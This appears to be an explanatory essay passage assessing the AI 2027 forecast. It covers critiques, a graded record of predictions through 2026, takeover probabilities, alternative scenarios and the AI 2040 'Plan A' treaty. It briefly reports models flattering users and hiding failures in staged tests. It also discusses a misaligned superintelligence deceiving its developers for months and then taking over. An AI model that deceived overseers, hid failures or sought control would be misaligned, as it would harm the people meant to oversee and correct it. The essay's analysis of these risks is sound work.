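Even an accurate trend line leaves out accidents. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Strange and important events will certainly happen, but adding any particular one would make the story less likely. Since surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up, AI develops faster in the single most likely story than in the median outcome.

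Suppose a path without surprises has a 12% chance and leads to superintelligence in 2027, while 22 other paths each have one surprise, a 4% chance and a later date. The path without surprises is three times as likely as any other, but there is still an 88% chance that superintelligence comes after 2027. This explains how the writers could honestly present 2027 as the most likely year without expecting superintelligence that year.

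Some critics doubt that the political events in AI 2027 would unfold so smoothly. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* doubts that the White House could notice a problem, assemble a committee and hold a vote within a month. Inference Magazine objects that American officials in the story are jubilant at the chance to defeat China, when real governments would be terrified of undermining nuclear deterrence. It also objects that every other country merely watches. Its reviewer found the story less frightening because the disaster required leaders to behave irresponsibly. Johnson's advisers in 1965 show that experienced officials can make grave mistakes, but the scenario depends on officials making a specific series of mistakes very quickly.

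The same reviewer questions the scenario's economics of research. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder but has only about five million chips for experiments, or 25 per copy. He argues that researchers are already short of chips, so faster programmers would mostly spend longer waiting for them. He expected superhuman coders to speed up research by somewhere between 20% and a factor of three, compared with a factor of five in the scenario. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls within his range, but Anthropic reached that speedup before any model met the definition of a superhuman coder. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, though it could still apply at higher speeds.

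Real events have already differed from the scenario in at least one way. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and several rival companies supported him. Nothing similar happens in the scenario's account of 2026.

### The record so far

The writers wanted people to be able to check their predictions, and they have graded them more than once. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. In August AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The table shows some of the results from both gradings.

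| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| It is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| AI scores 85% on a test of real software problems by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of US rivals | The gap was zero to two months |
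| Chinese models are about six months behind | The gap was about seven months |
| China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | The group saw no sign of this by August |
| The leader can keep out major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | The group thought Anthropic and OpenAI could not |

The group said its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, though the group suspected that the survey was a poor measure.

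Outside assessments are broadly similar. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) credits the scenario with foreseeing that AI agents would do very well in coding and research while consumers showed little interest in them. OpenAI's shopping feature, for instance, had disappointing results in a trial with Walmart. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an unaffiliated project, gives each prediction one of six grades, such as "confirmed", "behind" or "not yet testable", and lists the evidence for and against it. It uses the writers' own gradings as one of its reference points, so its grades are not fully independent of theirs.

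Grading also depends on judgement and on estimates that can be revised. A reader asked AI Futures Project why it counted descriptions of OpenBrain's Agent-1 as mostly correct when, by the group's own graph, no model yet had Agent-1's abilities. In a reply to an outside grading on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said the grade for AI's contribution to research was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of where AI started in 2025.

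AI 2027 did best on coding and revenue, where its writers could extend existing trends. It did worse on how governments and the public would act, where the writers had to rely on war games and their own judgement. It made too few political predictions to be sure of this difference, but the later parts of the scenario depend heavily on politics.

### Does a good start support the ending?

The two endings share every event up to the committee's decision in late 2027, so nothing that has happened by December 2026 can be evidence for the ending in which everyone dies over the one in which people survive.

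Accurate early predictions can still raise the probability of extinction by this route, which requires AI to become superhuman quickly and a misaligned system then to take over and kill people. Suppose someone in April 2025 gave fast progress a 20% chance, and gave takeover a 30% chance if fast progress occurred, for a total of 6%. If events since then raise their estimate of fast progress to 60%, the total triples to 18%. Someone who dismissed the scenario because they expected AI to stall ought to reconsider. But the whole increase comes from the first estimate, and accurate predictions of revenue and coding ability cannot raise the total above 30%, the chance of takeover given fast progress.

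The two numbers may be connected, since faster progress leaves less time for safety research, but the scenario's record so far does not test that causal claim. The misalignment predictions that can be checked so far are mild. AI 2027 predicted that models in 2025 would flatter users and sometimes hide failures in staged tests, which its writers knew was already happening. It also predicted no unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, though its writers could not decide whether a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler" was a counterexample. None of this shows whether a system much smarter than its developers would deceive them for months and then attack.

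In November 2026 Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose forecasts are later than his. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an explosion in AI capabilities before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that most current ones seem fairly nice.

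The takeover itself requires further assumptions. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects to the assumption that the leading AI quickly gains "godlike" economic and destructive powers. If other countries and companies also had strong AI, they could use it to improve their defences. The gaps between developers have been small since 2025, which makes this objection somewhat stronger, but the small gaps would matter less if all the leading systems were misaligned in similar ways.

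### Five futures, and one to aim for

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, tried to avoid anchoring on a single story. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could shape AI development and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone has a reliable method of alignment, and whether countries sign a binding safety treaty. They discarded those of the 512 possible sets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and developed five scenarios with alternative endings. In one, AI reaches a plateau. In the others, a few large companies dominate, the great powers negotiate, they enter an arms race, or AI takes off and humans may lose control.

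This design makes it easier to see what the researchers left out. For example, they ruled out an all-out race between the United States and China unless AI had already begun to automate research. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and it is debatable, since governments might race because they expect automation soon. The researchers also dropped futures in which powerful free-to-download models cause no large-scale harm, because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because they considered those futures unlikely. Readers therefore can't treat the share of bad endings as a probability, and the researchers deliberately gave no likelihoods.

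The five scenarios also do not provide an independent check on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on them, and the researchers took some of their upper limits on computing power from the AI Futures Project.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", which the group describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

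Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the agreement. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. Those systems work on the alignment problem under guard. Around 2040, if everyone is confident of the results, people give aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons and other ultimate powers, while human governments continue to make policy.

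One reason for not waiting longer is that past agreements have been short-lived. Alexander points out that the main US-Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, so a deal on AI might not hold for fifty years. Another reason is that the hidden 1.5% of chips might be enough to train a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade.

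Plan A assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when that helps it. This exempts the United States from the test in *Scenario Scrutiny*. The exemption is reasonable in a recommendation addressed to the United States, but it means the story can't show that the country would choose the plan. One reader noted that the plan requires American leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, and asked why they wouldn't take over the AI companies instead. Neither a delay until 2040 nor an earlier arrival would settle whether the plan was wise, so critics have to ask whether inspectors could find the chips, whether China would sign, and whether the plan would still help if Washington followed only half of it.
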